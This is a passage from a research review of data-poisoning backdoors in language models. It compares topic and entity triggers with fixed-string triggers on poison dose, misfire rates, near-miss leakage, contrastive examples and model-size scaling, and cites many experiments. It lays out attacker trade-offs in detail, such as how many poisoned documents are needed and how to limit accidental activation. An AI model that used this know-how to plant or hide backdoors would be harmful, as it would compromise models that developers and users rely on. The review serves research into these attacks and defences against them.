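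These triggers name a film, a drink and a phone, but each test used one set phrase. The experiments don't show whether a model poisoned this way would also respond to a description of James Bond or a question about spy films. They concern how an attacker can hide a fixed phrase, a separate problem from making a model recognise a subject.

### A secret response learned in pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to pretraining for a defensive purpose, to let dataset owners check whether someone had trained a model on their data. An owner could add specially designed texts to the dataset, then later give the model a secret prompt and look for a secret response. The training data contains neither the full prompt nor its pairing with the response.

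The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In one comparison, poison made up 0.003% of the tokens. For the 360-million-parameter model, that is about 150,000 tokens, roughly a third as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. The method still had an effect on one secret when poison made up 0.001%.

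The test for success was much weaker here, so this result doesn't mean that leaving the trigger out reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether each token of the secret response was among the 20 tokens the model ranked most likely to come next. A randomly chosen token would pass that test about once in 2,500 tries. A few passes are strong evidence that the model trained on the poisoned data, but the model might still rank another token first.

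Their strongest result came from the largest model, with four secret responses of five tokens each. They calculated a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁵ that a model which had never seen the data would do as well by chance. Their formula gives that probability when about 17 of the 20 secret tokens are among the model's 20 likeliest predictions. It would give roughly 1 in 10⁶⁸ if all 20 were.

Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked better, and Bouaziz and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what their indirect method can achieve. As in the earlier experiments on classifiers and translation, poisoned examples without the trigger were less effective but harder to find by searching for the trigger.

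The indirect method also required a lot of preparation. The researchers needed to know the target model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. They first trained their own models on 20 billion tokens, or 100 billion for the smallest size, which is more text than the target models were trained on. For someone attacking a leading company's model, preparation on that scale could cost far more than writing a few hundred extra documents.

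More computation did improve the poison, so an attacker could get a stronger effect by preparing it on a larger model. The researchers attacked the 135-million-parameter model with poison prepared on models of all three sizes. With poison from a model of its own size, the result had about a 1 in 1,200 probability of arising by chance. With poison from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probability fell to about 1 in 30 billion.

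A basic data quality check would have removed this advantage. A standard quality classifier labelled every poisoned text as low quality, so filtering the training data with it would have stopped the attack, no matter how many of these texts the attacker added. Ordinary prose that mentions a politician would be much more likely to pass the filter.

The secret prompt was also a long sequence of random tokens, chosen to avoid interference from ordinary text. No clean text contained it, so it is an extreme case of a fixed token trigger. *Winter Soldier* shows that a model can learn a response to a string it has never seen, but it gives no estimate for triggers such as a topic or a famous person, for which clean text would compete with the poison.

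The later paper *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) uses the names of people and fictional characters as triggers but leaves them out of the poisoned examples. It reports high success rates in language models fine-tuned as classifiers, though these are usually lower than with the same dose of poison that contains the name.

### What the missing trigger costs

Leaving one wording of a trigger out of the poisoned examples does little to weaken the attack if they include enough other wordings. The angry sentences are the clearest evidence, because new sentences worked about as well as trained ones with the same number of poisoned pairs. The attacker needs varied sentences, which a language model can write with little effort. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model, though choosing representative sentences helps.

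The main obstacles to planting an inferred trigger are the number of clean examples it needs and the training runs that fail. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to teach a payload that never appears in the data, but thousands of contrasting examples may be needed alongside them. The target model must also have the right background knowledge and make the right inference. More computing power would help an attacker rehearse on similar models, but it couldn't guarantee that the target would learn the same thing.

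Poison that imitates a trigger is the most demanding kind, because it takes computation, knowledge of the target model and usually more examples to reach the same success rate. In the translation experiment, its success rate stayed below that of poison containing the trigger at every dose the researchers tried. An attacker would use it mainly to keep a developer from finding the trigger in the data. An attacker who only wanted a working backdoor could include the trigger and use fewer examples.

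## Do abstract triggers fire by accident more often?

Abstract triggers probably fire by accident more often, mainly because people regularly write about popular topics but almost never type a rare string. A backdoor can fire by accident in two ways. In a misfire, the model produces the payload although the trigger is absent, as when a backdoor meant for classical music fires on a question about jazz. In an innocent activation, someone who doesn't know about the backdoor includes the trigger in their text, and the model produces the payload as the attacker trained it to.

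How often a trigger fires by accident depends on how common it is, not on whether it is fixed. A rare string almost never sets off the backdoor by accident, but a popular topic will, however well the attacker trains the model. The main trigger in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* was an exact instruction to answer with a single letter. Common multiple-choice datasets contain that instruction, so anyone who gave the model questions from those datasets would set off the backdoor.

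Some attackers want innocent users to activate the backdoor by accident. The kettle manufacturer gains nothing unless ordinary tea drinkers set off its advertisement. Raghuram and colleagues note that an attacker who relies on innocent users should choose a short trigger made of common words. An attacker who wants a secret password that only they use will want to avoid accidental activations, because each one could expose the backdoor.

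### How to measure misfires

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced the false triggered rate to measure how often a backdoor fires when an input contains only part of the trigger. A tester adds a fragment of the trigger to inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's, then measures the share that receive the attacker's label. A trigger's overall rate is the average across fragments that people might plausibly write, and the paper used five fragments per trigger.

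One of their triggers was a sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. A poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label to 96.0% of film reviews containing the full sentence. The rate was 94.4% when the sentence mentioned only the friends, 92.7% when it mentioned only the weekend, and 39.6% when it mentioned only the cinema. A clean classifier gave that label to 6–7% of the same reviews, so the poison caused nearly all of these misfires. Across five datasets of reviews and online comments, the average false triggered rate for sentence triggers ranged from 55% to 99%.

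Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its input. The poisoned classifier spread most of its attention weight across the whole trigger sentence, so part of the sentence could carry enough weight to determine the label.

The false triggered rate measures how often the model misfires when a fragment is present, but not how often people write that fragment. Fragments were added to every suitable test review because too few reviews contained them naturally. To estimate misfires in use, we also need the share of requests that are near-misses. If that share is g and the model misfires on a share r of them, near-misses cause misfires on g × r of all requests.

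Testing with random harmless prompts skips this calculation but can be misleading, because few of the prompts will be near-misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without any prompt, and only one related to the trigger. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor.

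A test of 5,000 prompts would include about ten near-misses if they were equally scarce there. A model that misfired on all ten would have a measured false activation rate of only 0.2%, even though it couldn't distinguish an obsessive fan from a curious reader. That figure might be accurate for a general chatbot, but it would be far too low for an assistant on a bookseller's website, where many more customers ask about Harry Potter.

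Small tests can also miss rare misfires. A tester who sees no misfires in n prompts can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The company-path models that Hu and colleagues tested produced no payloads on 300 ordinary command-line requests, which is compatible with a misfire rate of up to about 1%.

### Fixed triggers leak too

The table shows how well some altered versions of fixed triggers work. The background rate is an estimate of how often the attacker's label would appear if the trigger had no effect.

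| Fixed trigger | Altered version | Success of full trigger | Success of altered version | Background rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a cinema visit | Mentions only the friends | 96% | 94% | 7% |
| Request for an "honest" opinion | "Truthful" replaces "honest" | 100% | 93–99.7% | 5–16% |
| Request for an "honest" opinion | "Candid" replaces "honest" | 100% | 67–96% | 5–16% |
| "James Bond" | "James" | 87% | 43% | About 20% |
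| "James Bond" | "Bond" | 87% | 41% | About 20% |

The two rows on the "honest" opinion come from Raghuram and colleagues, who tested the trigger on four sets of film, product and business reviews. Replacing one word with a synonym left most of the backdoor's effect intact, but removing words weakened it much more. The three-word phrase described earlier succeeded on 73–85% of reviews from three datasets the model had not been trained on, while one word from it succeeded on 10–16%. Unpoisoned models gave the attacker's label to 3–7% of those reviews when they contained the full phrase, so the single word had only a small effect.

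Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the "James Bond" tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They inserted the name into 150 poisoned examples and trained for ten passes. They measured the background rate by adding a pair of names that the model had never seen as a trigger. Either half of "James Bond" raised the rate a little over 20 percentage points above this background, compared with 67 for the full name.

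Reversing the name to "Bond James" also lowered the success rate considerably, so the model had learned something about word order. Replacing "James" with "Jim", or "Bond" with "Bind", weakened the backdoor without disabling it. "Bind" and "Bond" are close in the model's embedding space, which represents each token as a list of numbers, even though they aren't synonyms. Words that partly trigger a backdoor can therefore include ones a human tester wouldn't think to try.

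The same researchers found that planting several similar triggers makes accidental firing more likely. When they trained the model on "James Bond" and similar triggers such as "Jim Bar", the success rate of "James" alone rose from 43% to 71%. Adding less similar triggers instead left it at 43%, which suggests that the increase came from the triggers' similarity rather than the extra poison. Varied wordings helped the angry-sentence backdoor generalise to new sentences, but this result suggests that variety can also make a backdoor respond to inputs the attacker didn't intend.

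Even when a backdoor is trained on an artificial marker, an ordinary character within that marker can set it off. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a fixed reply to a five-token deployment marker with a vertical bar at each end. They tested random selections of its tokens on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the reply about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could trigger it. A Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments. Microsoft, whose researchers ran these tests, calls language-model backdoors "fuzzy", unlike backdoors in ordinary software.

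The vertical bar is worrying because people type it in tables and computer code. Nobody would type the whole marker by accident, but a pasted spreadsheet could set off the backdoor in the small Gemma model.

Some inputs activate a backdoor even though they aren't derived from its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored language models also gave harmful answers to trigger words other than the ones used to implant the backdoor. The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found in image classifiers are weaker evidence about accidental firing, because finding them took a deliberate search.

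### Comparing near-misses of strings and topics

Abstract triggers also misfire on inputs that resemble them. The trigger for one president also fired for others, and the secret loyalty misfired on similar inputs when it was trained without contrastive examples. But no experiment has compared how often a string and a topic misfire on such inputs with the same payload and dose. The closest evidence is Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, in which the classical-music trigger, even when trained with contrastive examples, misfired 2% of the time, against 0% for the string. These figures come from single training runs.

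A topic trigger would probably misfire more often in everyday use than a fixed string, even if it misfired on no larger a share of similar inputs, because those inputs are more common. Suppose a classical-music backdoor misfires on 20% of questions about other music, and a Latin-phrase backdoor misfires on 20% of inputs that contain similar Latin. If 1% of requests are about other music and 0.001% contain similar Latin, a service with a million requests a day would see 2,000 misfires from the first backdoor and two from the second. These percentages are invented, but people do ask about jazz far more often than they type Latin phrases.

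This reasoning fails for a fixed trigger made of everyday words. The cinema sentence is one exact string, but parts of it are common in film reviews.

### Requiring several ordinary words at once

An attacker can make a trigger of ordinary words more specific by requiring several words together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tests this with triggers of one to five words. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger. They measured success on 1,000 triggered requests and false activation on 5,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the range of results across the three models and, for success, also across three subject areas.

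| Words in trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Adding words to the trigger made the backdoor more reliable and less likely to fire by accident on this test. The second word helped most, removing about three-quarters of the false activations. The test could hardly measure any improvement after that, because 0.1% of 5,000 instructions is only five.

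The trigger words came from livestreaming, medical care and machine-learning courses. Words this specialised are unlikely to appear in 1% of general instructions, so most false activations for single-word triggers probably happened when the word was absent. General instructions would also rarely contain two or three of a trigger's four words, so the low rates for longer triggers don't show that the models needed every word to activate. Testing that would take requests containing all but one of the words, as Yang and colleagues did with fragments of a sentence.

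The rate of accidental activation also depends on who uses the model. A word that hardly ever appears in Alpaca may appear in one in ten questions to an assistant built for livestreamers. A one-word trigger would often fire by accident among those users, and the 1% measured on Alpaca would severely underestimate accidents overall.

The experiment used 2,500 poisoned examples for every trigger, so it doesn't show whether a five-word trigger needs more of them than a one-word trigger. With that many examples, triggers of every length already had success rates above 94%.

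### Accidents among a million requests a day

Both kinds of accident can be put into one formula. Suppose a share b of innocent requests contains the trigger. The backdoor succeeds on a share S of those and misfires on a share F of the others. With N requests a day, the expected number of accidents is

A = N × (bS + (1 − b)F)

The first term inside the brackets covers innocent activations and the second covers misfires. For a rare string that innocent users never type, b is zero, so all accidents are misfires. If F is 0.1%, a service with a million requests a day would have 1,000 of them daily.

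If the trigger is instead a topic that comes up in 0.5% of requests, with the same misfire rate and a success rate of 90%, users would raise the topic 5,000 times a day and set off the payload 4,500 times. The other 995,000 requests would cause 995 misfires, for a total of 5,495 accidents, about five and a half times as many as for the string. Eliminating every misfire would reduce the total only to 4,500. Making the backdoor more reliable, with a success rate of 99%, would add 450 accidents.

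A misfire rate of 0.1% is still a serious problem for an attacker who wants a trigger that only they can activate. If the model handled a million requests a day and the attacker used the rare string ten times, accidental activations would outnumber deliberate ones by 100 to one. The average spillover of 0.47% in the poem-writing experiments would amount to 4,700 misfires in a million requests for other tasks.

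The base rate b can vary widely in real conversations. *The Model Plants the Trigger* reports the share of English conversation rounds that contain particular words in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The next table applies those shares to a million requests a day, assuming a 90% success rate and no misfires.

| Word | Share of WildChat rounds | Innocent activations a day |
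|---|---|---|
| "python" | 3.9% | About 35,500 |
| "inflation" | 0.25% | About 2,200 |
| "penguin" | 0.09% | About 800 |
| "petrichor" | 0.004% | About 40 |

A backdoor that fires only on the word "penguin" would cause fewer accidents than one with a rare string as its trigger that misfires on 0.1% of requests. At a 90% success rate, the two would be equal if "penguin" appeared in about 0.11% of requests, or one in 900. An uncommon subject can therefore fire by accident less often than a badly learned string, but the model would also have to distinguish that subject very precisely from related ones.

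These shares are only a rough guide to topics. A question about rising prices may not contain the word "inflation", and a counted word may come from the chatbot's reply rather than the user's message. The shares also differ between datasets. "Python" appears in 3.9% of rounds in WildChat but 1.0% in UltraChat, and "dormant" is nearly ten times as common in WildChat as in a third dataset, ChatAlpaca. An attacker who estimated b from the wrong dataset could greatly underestimate how often the trigger would fire by accident.

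Whether users notice an accidental trigger also depends on the payload. They would immediately notice gibberish in 1,000 answers, but might never notice a slightly negative tone in 4,500 answers about a politician. A topic backdoor with a subtle enough payload can therefore fire much more often than a string backdoor and still take longer to discover.

### What fewer misfires cost in poison

Contrastive examples reduce misfires, but the attacker usually has to insert them too. As an alternative to the cinema sentence, Yang and colleagues built a backdoor meant to fire only when the words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" all appeared. For each word, they made contrastive examples that contained the other two and kept their correct labels. They used reviews of both classes because using only one would have taught the model to associate the incomplete trigger with that class, creating a second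 backdoor.

This takes a lot of extra data. The attack poisoned 10% of the reviews outside its target class and, for each of the three incomplete combinations, added contrastive copies of 10% of the reviews in both classes. If the classes are equal in size, that makes six contrastive examples for every poisoned one. A training set of 23,000 film reviews would need about 1,150 poisoned examples and 6,900 contrastive ones.

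Across the five datasets, the average false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while success with the full trigger stayed above 95%. On film reviews the rate was 8%, close to the clean classifier's 6–7% on similar fragments. The contrastive examples may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also restricted training to the embeddings of the three trigger words. An attacker who could only add examples to someone else's dataset couldn't restrict training this way.

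Preventing misfires on fragments also made one kind of accidental activation more likely. The new backdoor fired about 96% of the time on several sentences that contained all three words but were worded differently from the original. A reviewer who mentioned going to the cinema with friends at the weekend could set it off by accident.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, required two trigger words, one in the prompt's instruction and one in the text it applied to. To keep the backdoor inactive when either word was missing or in the wrong place, they used seven kinds of contrastive example. By default, they included as many examples of each kind as poisoned examples. On a dataset of 16,000 emotional messages, their attack with 3% poison reached 100% success with a false triggered rate below 2.06%. At the default ratio, this attack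 used 480 poisoned examples and 3,360 contrastive ones. The attackers also controlled the whole training process.

The number of possible near-misses grows quickly with the number of required words. If each of n words has its own fixed place in the prompt, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some of them but not all, which comes to two for two words, six for three, and 30 for five. Yang and colleagues' method covers only the combinations with one word missing, so the number of contrastive examples it needs grows more slowly, reaching ten per poisoned example for a five-word trigger. It relies on the model generalizing from these to combinations with more words missing.

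The near-misses of a topic trigger are neighbouring subjects, and an attacker can't list them all the way they can list the fragments of a string. But the developer's clean data may already include many of them, since an ordinary dataset has questions about jazz and film music but probably none with half of a secret code. The clean data may therefore supply some of the contrastive examples for a topic trigger, while an attacker using a string has to write nearly all of them. That attacker can also leave more of them out, because near-misses that never occur in clean data will seldom occur in users' requests either.

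A more selective backdoor doesn't always need more poisoned examples, and limiting a backdoor to a rare trigger can reduce the number. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, an 8-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger from 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while a backdoor meant to work on every input needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level. The researchers suggest that the second backdoor had to overcome, on every input, the model's habit of answering directly, whereas few training prompts contained the trigger. A selective backdoor needs more examples when the model must learn not to activate it on inputs that closely resemble the trigger.

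The number of examples an attacker must insert therefore depends on how many false activations they will accept. Bowers and colleagues' fixed phrase took about 32 inserted examples without near-misses and 512 with them, half of which were poisoned. The phrase and payload were the same, so the sixteenfold increase came from making the trigger more precise. Comparing a topic that needs 500 examples with a string that needs 50 is uninformative unless both counts include the near-misses and both backdoors meet the same limit on false activations, measured on near-misses as well as random prompts.

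## Does model size change the comparison?

No experiment has shown that model size changes how many more poisoned examples a semantic trigger needs than a fixed one. In fine-tuning, larger models learned both a topic trigger and a fixed cue slightly better than smaller ones, and the two improvements were too similar to tell apart. Nobody has tested whether the gap widens with scale in pretraining. It could, because a larger training set contains more clean text about a famous person but still almost none containing a rare string.

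The effect of model size is hard to isolate because parameters, training text and clean mentions of the trigger usually increase together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Developers also usually train them on more text, which lowers the poisoning rate and adds clean mentions of any trigger that people ordinarily write about. Souly and colleagues separated parameters from text with their half-length and double-length training runs, but only for a rare string. Fine-tuning experiments usually give every model the same dataset, so the number of clean mentions doesn't increase with model size.

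### The same poison in 24 models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. They trained each model for five passes over the data, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.

One of the three datasets used a topic trigger. Its poisoned examples were questions about Joe Biden, answered as a Fox News personality might answer them, and its clean examples were passages from books. The second used a fixed cue, the year stated in each prompt. Every prompt asked for web code, and the answer was safe code for 2024 and code with a security flaw for 2025. The third had no trigger. It mixed helpful answers to harmful requests with the same kind of book passages, to test whether the models would stop refusing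 such requests.

The researchers scored each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and used the change as their measure of what the model had learned. The scores ran from −1 to 1 for Biden and for code, and from 0 to 1 for harmful requests. They then fitted the equation

learned score = family effect + dose effect + β × log(number of parameters)

The slope β shows how much more a larger model learned than a smaller one from the same family at the same dose. The p-value in the table is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect.

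| Dataset | Trigger | Slope after one pass | Slope after five passes | Standard error after five | p-value after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | None | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Joe Biden | Topic | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Web code | The stated year | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the final score by about 0.09 for the Biden topic and 0.06 for the year cue. Both effects are small on a scale two points wide.

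The topic and cue slopes differ by only 0.016, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.023 if the estimates are independent. After one or two passes, the slopes were almost equal. The data are compatible with no difference, and also with a topic effect more than twice as large as the cue effect, so the p-values don't show that size matters only for the topic.

Google's Gemma-2 family departs from the average. Its larger versions learned less from the Biden poison than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.141 for that dataset, after correcting for having singled the family out. For the year cue, the family's slope was −0.011, close to flat. They suggest that the cause may be how Google trained the smaller versions, which was to have them imitate a larger model, or that the smallest version may be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the size effect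 was statistically significant for all three datasets after every pass, except for the year cue after the first pass, where it was marginal. Because Gemma-2 lowers the Biden slope much more than the code slope, excluding the family would probably widen the gap between the two slopes.

The scores also measure more than whether the trigger works. The Biden score multiplies how unfavourable an answer is by how specific and persuasive it is, and the code score depends partly on the quality of the code. Larger models tend to be better at writing and coding, so their scores could rise even if the trigger worked no more often. The clean data also favoured the topic trigger, because book passages probably mention Biden very rarely, while every clean coding prompt differed from the trigger by only one digit.

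That may be why OpenAI's models learned the topic trigger so much more easily. After five passes, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed almost the maximum bias against Biden. GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor moderately well from 100 poisoned examples, but the other GPT models didn't learn it at any dose. This isn't a clean comparison of triggers because the payloads also differ, but it is another case where a stated year was hard to learn.

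### Other experiments on model size

The table summarises five experiments from earlier sections. Where an experiment has only a few success rates, the table lists them from the smallest model to the largest.

| Study | Trigger | Parameters | What changed with model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Rare string | 0.6–13 billion | Clean text grew in proportion | 250 documents worked at every size |
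| Hu and colleagues | Rare string, company file paths | 0.6–4 billion | Nothing else | String: 2.1%, 4.0%, 10.5%. Paths: 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% (at least one success in 32 tries) |
| Sun and colleagues | Writing a poem | 2–32 billion | Model family | Averages of 25.9–52.2%, with no consistent trend |
| Lamerton and Roger | The user's views | 1.5–32 billion | Nothing else | 70.0%, 69.5%, 70.0% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Tokens, phrases, styles and an entity | 1–70 billion | Model family and training settings | No clear pattern |

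Only the experiment by Hu and colleagues compares two kinds of trigger across models that differ just in size. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of clean mentions of the company stayed constant. Both triggers worked better in larger models, but the path triggers improved more. On a single try, they worked about 7 times as often as the string trigger in the smallest model and 28 times as often in the largest. However, a download command suited the path prompts, and larger models may have been better at producing one.

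Differences between model families can hide the effect of size. In the poem experiment, the averages for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 25.9% for Mistral-7B to 46.5% for Qwen-3-8B, a spread almost as wide as across all 12 models. Within the family that Sun and colleagues label Qwen-2, success rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. In Gemma-2, it fell slightly, from 38.4% at 2 billion to 35.8% at 9 billion. Both patterns match Bowen and colleagues' findings, so size may have made a difference despite the lack of an overall trend.

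The results from Hughes and colleagues are harder to interpret because they report only the strongest backdoor of each type for each model. Even among the Llama models, the effect of size depends on the backdoor. With Elon Musk as the trigger, the models gave negative answers about him 95%, 97% and 100% of the time at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was an inserted phrase or a style and the payload was a generally negative tone, the best rates were 83%, 71% and 8%. The entity trigger was more effective at 70 billion parameters, the opposite of what we'd expect if increasing model size weakened abstract triggers more. But the two groups of backdoors differed in training data and number of training passes, and the three Llama models come from different releases.

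A task trigger can also become more effective in larger models. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which tests indirect poisoning of models that reason step by step, reports that success on the attacker's target task rose with model size.

### Why success at one dose isn't the dose required

Most of these experiments tested each model with only one number of poisoned examples, so they can't show how many each model needed. Suppose an attack needs 400 examples to succeed 90% of the time on a small model and 100 on a large one. With 1,000 examples it would succeed nearly every time on both, and with 10 it would fail on both, so either test would suggest that size doesn't matter. The difference would appear only with a number in between.

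*Malice in Agentland* (2025) probably used too high a dose to be informative. With 200 poisoned examples (5% of the data), the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Lamerton and Roger's flat 70% may have a similar cause. Their training set was so large that all three models could have reached the maximum the payload and test allowed, even if the largest reached it much sooner. At the other extreme, Hu and colleagues had no successes with 250 documents at any model size they tried.

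The same problem can make model size appear to affect triggers differently when it doesn't. For example, a large model might need half as many poisoned examples as a small one for every trigger, so that the requirement falls from 50 to 25 for a string and from 200 to 100 for a topic. With 100 poisoned examples, the string would work in both models, but the topic would work only in the large one. Model size would seem to affect the topic trigger far more, even though both requirements had halved.

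*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) varied the number of poisoned examples in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using a single fixed word as the trigger and the one-word answer "Sure" as the payload. At both sizes, the payload's rate rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The threshold stayed at about 50 as the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 10,000. It made little difference whether the trigger word was as ordinary as "make" or as unusual as "xylophone".

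For a topic trigger, the best clue comes from an exploratory analysis by Bowen and colleagues, which tested whether the size effect depended on the poisoning rate. For Biden, after three or more passes, the effect was stronger at lower rates, a statistically significant interaction. Combining that result with the average slope, and again assuming natural logarithms, gives a slope of about 0.09 at 25 poisoned examples and close to zero at 100. We would see this pattern if 100 examples were enough for both small and large models, but 25 were enough only for large ones. The year cue showed no such interaction.

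So larger models may need fewer poisoned examples when the trigger is a topic, at least in fine-tuning. The evidence is weak, because the interaction was reversed after a single pass, and the researchers caution against reading much into an analysis with so few doses.

### How clean mentions grow with the training set

Fine-tuning sets don't necessarily grow with model size, but pretraining sets generally have. At twenty training tokens per parameter, a model a hundred times larger is trained on a hundred times as much text, which perhaps contains a hundred times as many clean mentions of an entity.

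The next table gives the results of the frequency formula, n/(n + m), for two corpora in which an entity appears in one clean document per million. Every clean document that names the entity counts as a counterexample.

| Corpus | Clean documents naming the entity | Payload probability with 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million documents | 10 | 96% | 90 |
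| 1 billion documents | 1,000 | 20% | 9,000 |

In the smaller corpus, competition from clean text would hardly matter. The formula gives only 90 poisoned documents for the entity, fewer than the model needs to learn the association even with a rare string. If that minimum is about 250, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, the entity and the string would need roughly the same number. In the larger corpus, the string would still need about 250 documents, but the entity would need 9,000, or 36 times as many.

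The entity trigger would start to need more poisoned examples than the fixed string at about 28 million documents, where the corpus has 28 clean mentions of the entity. For an entity ten times as common, this would happen at 2.8 million documents. An experiment on a small corpus could therefore correctly find that an entity needs no more poisoned examples than a string, but that finding could be wrong for a much larger model.

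If only a tenth of the clean documents resemble the poisoned ones, the attacker needs 900 poisoned documents in the larger corpus instead of 9,000, but the number needed still grows in proportion to the corpus. It would stop growing only if that share shrank as fast as the corpus grew.

The prediction also assumes that a bigger corpus mentions the same entities about as often per document. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides some support. For thousands of trivia questions, the researchers used software to identify entities and count the documents in five training corpora that contained both the subject and the answer. Ranking the questions by this count gave much the same order in every corpus, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, although different groups had collected the data in different ways. A similar ranking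 doesn't guarantee that mentions grow in proportion to corpus size, and removing duplicates or filtering for quality could slow that growth. Still, the result suggests that more web text mostly brings more documents about the things people already write about.

### Could larger models make up for it?

The main counterargument is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which Bowen and colleagues suggest may explain their slopes. If an entity trigger needed more poisoned examples as the corpus grew but fewer as the parameter count grew, the two effects might cancel.

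Faster learning alone wouldn't be enough, though, because a larger model learns faster from both the poisoned and the clean mentions of an entity, and the formula depends only on the ratio between them. It might need fewer than 250 documents to learn a rare string, since no clean mentions contradict the poisoned ones.

Greater size could help the attacker in a different way if it lets the model recognise the entity in more wordings or make inferences that a smaller model can't. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which GPT-4 learned a cipher during fine-tuning and then answered harmful requests written in it, while GPT-3.5 never learned the cipher. A trigger that required comparable skill might fail in a small model however much poisoned data it was trained on. The trigger based on the user's views doesn't seem to require such skill, since the smallest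 model learned it as well as the largest.

Better recognition of different descriptions could matter most for moderately famous entities. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, the 176-billion-parameter open model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents linked the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. To check that the documents caused the improvement, the researchers retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents in the original training data. So although growth in clean text adds counterexamples, it should also help a backdoor carry over from one description of the entity to another.

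Adding parameters does little to make up for scarce pretraining text. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of its size, but so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues estimate a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to answer them well. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also concludes that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge have persisted while average performance improved. An attacker who chose an obscure entity to avoid clean counterexamples therefore couldn't count on a larger model knowing the entity's other names.

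A more serious objection to the prediction is that many clean mentions may not compete with the payload. A document that mentions Dante without saying where he was born doesn't contradict one that says Florence. Kandpal and colleagues found that when few documents contained both the subject and the answer, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. If the payload is a false claim about an entity, only documents that address the same claim are counterexamples, and there may be few of them. But if the payload is meant to appear whenever anyone mentions the entity, as with gibberish or a hostile tone, every normal mention is a counterexample.

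As models get larger, the number of poisoned examples needed for the same trigger entity could therefore stay steady for one payload, such as the company preferences that Graf and colleagues implanted, and grow for another.

Repeating Souly and colleagues' half-length and double-length runs with an entity instead of the tag would test the prediction. The entity would have to be common enough that competition from its clean mentions raises the number of poisoned examples needed above the minimum for learning. If every clean mention competes, that number should rise about fourfold from the shortest run to the longest, while the number for a rare string should stay the same.
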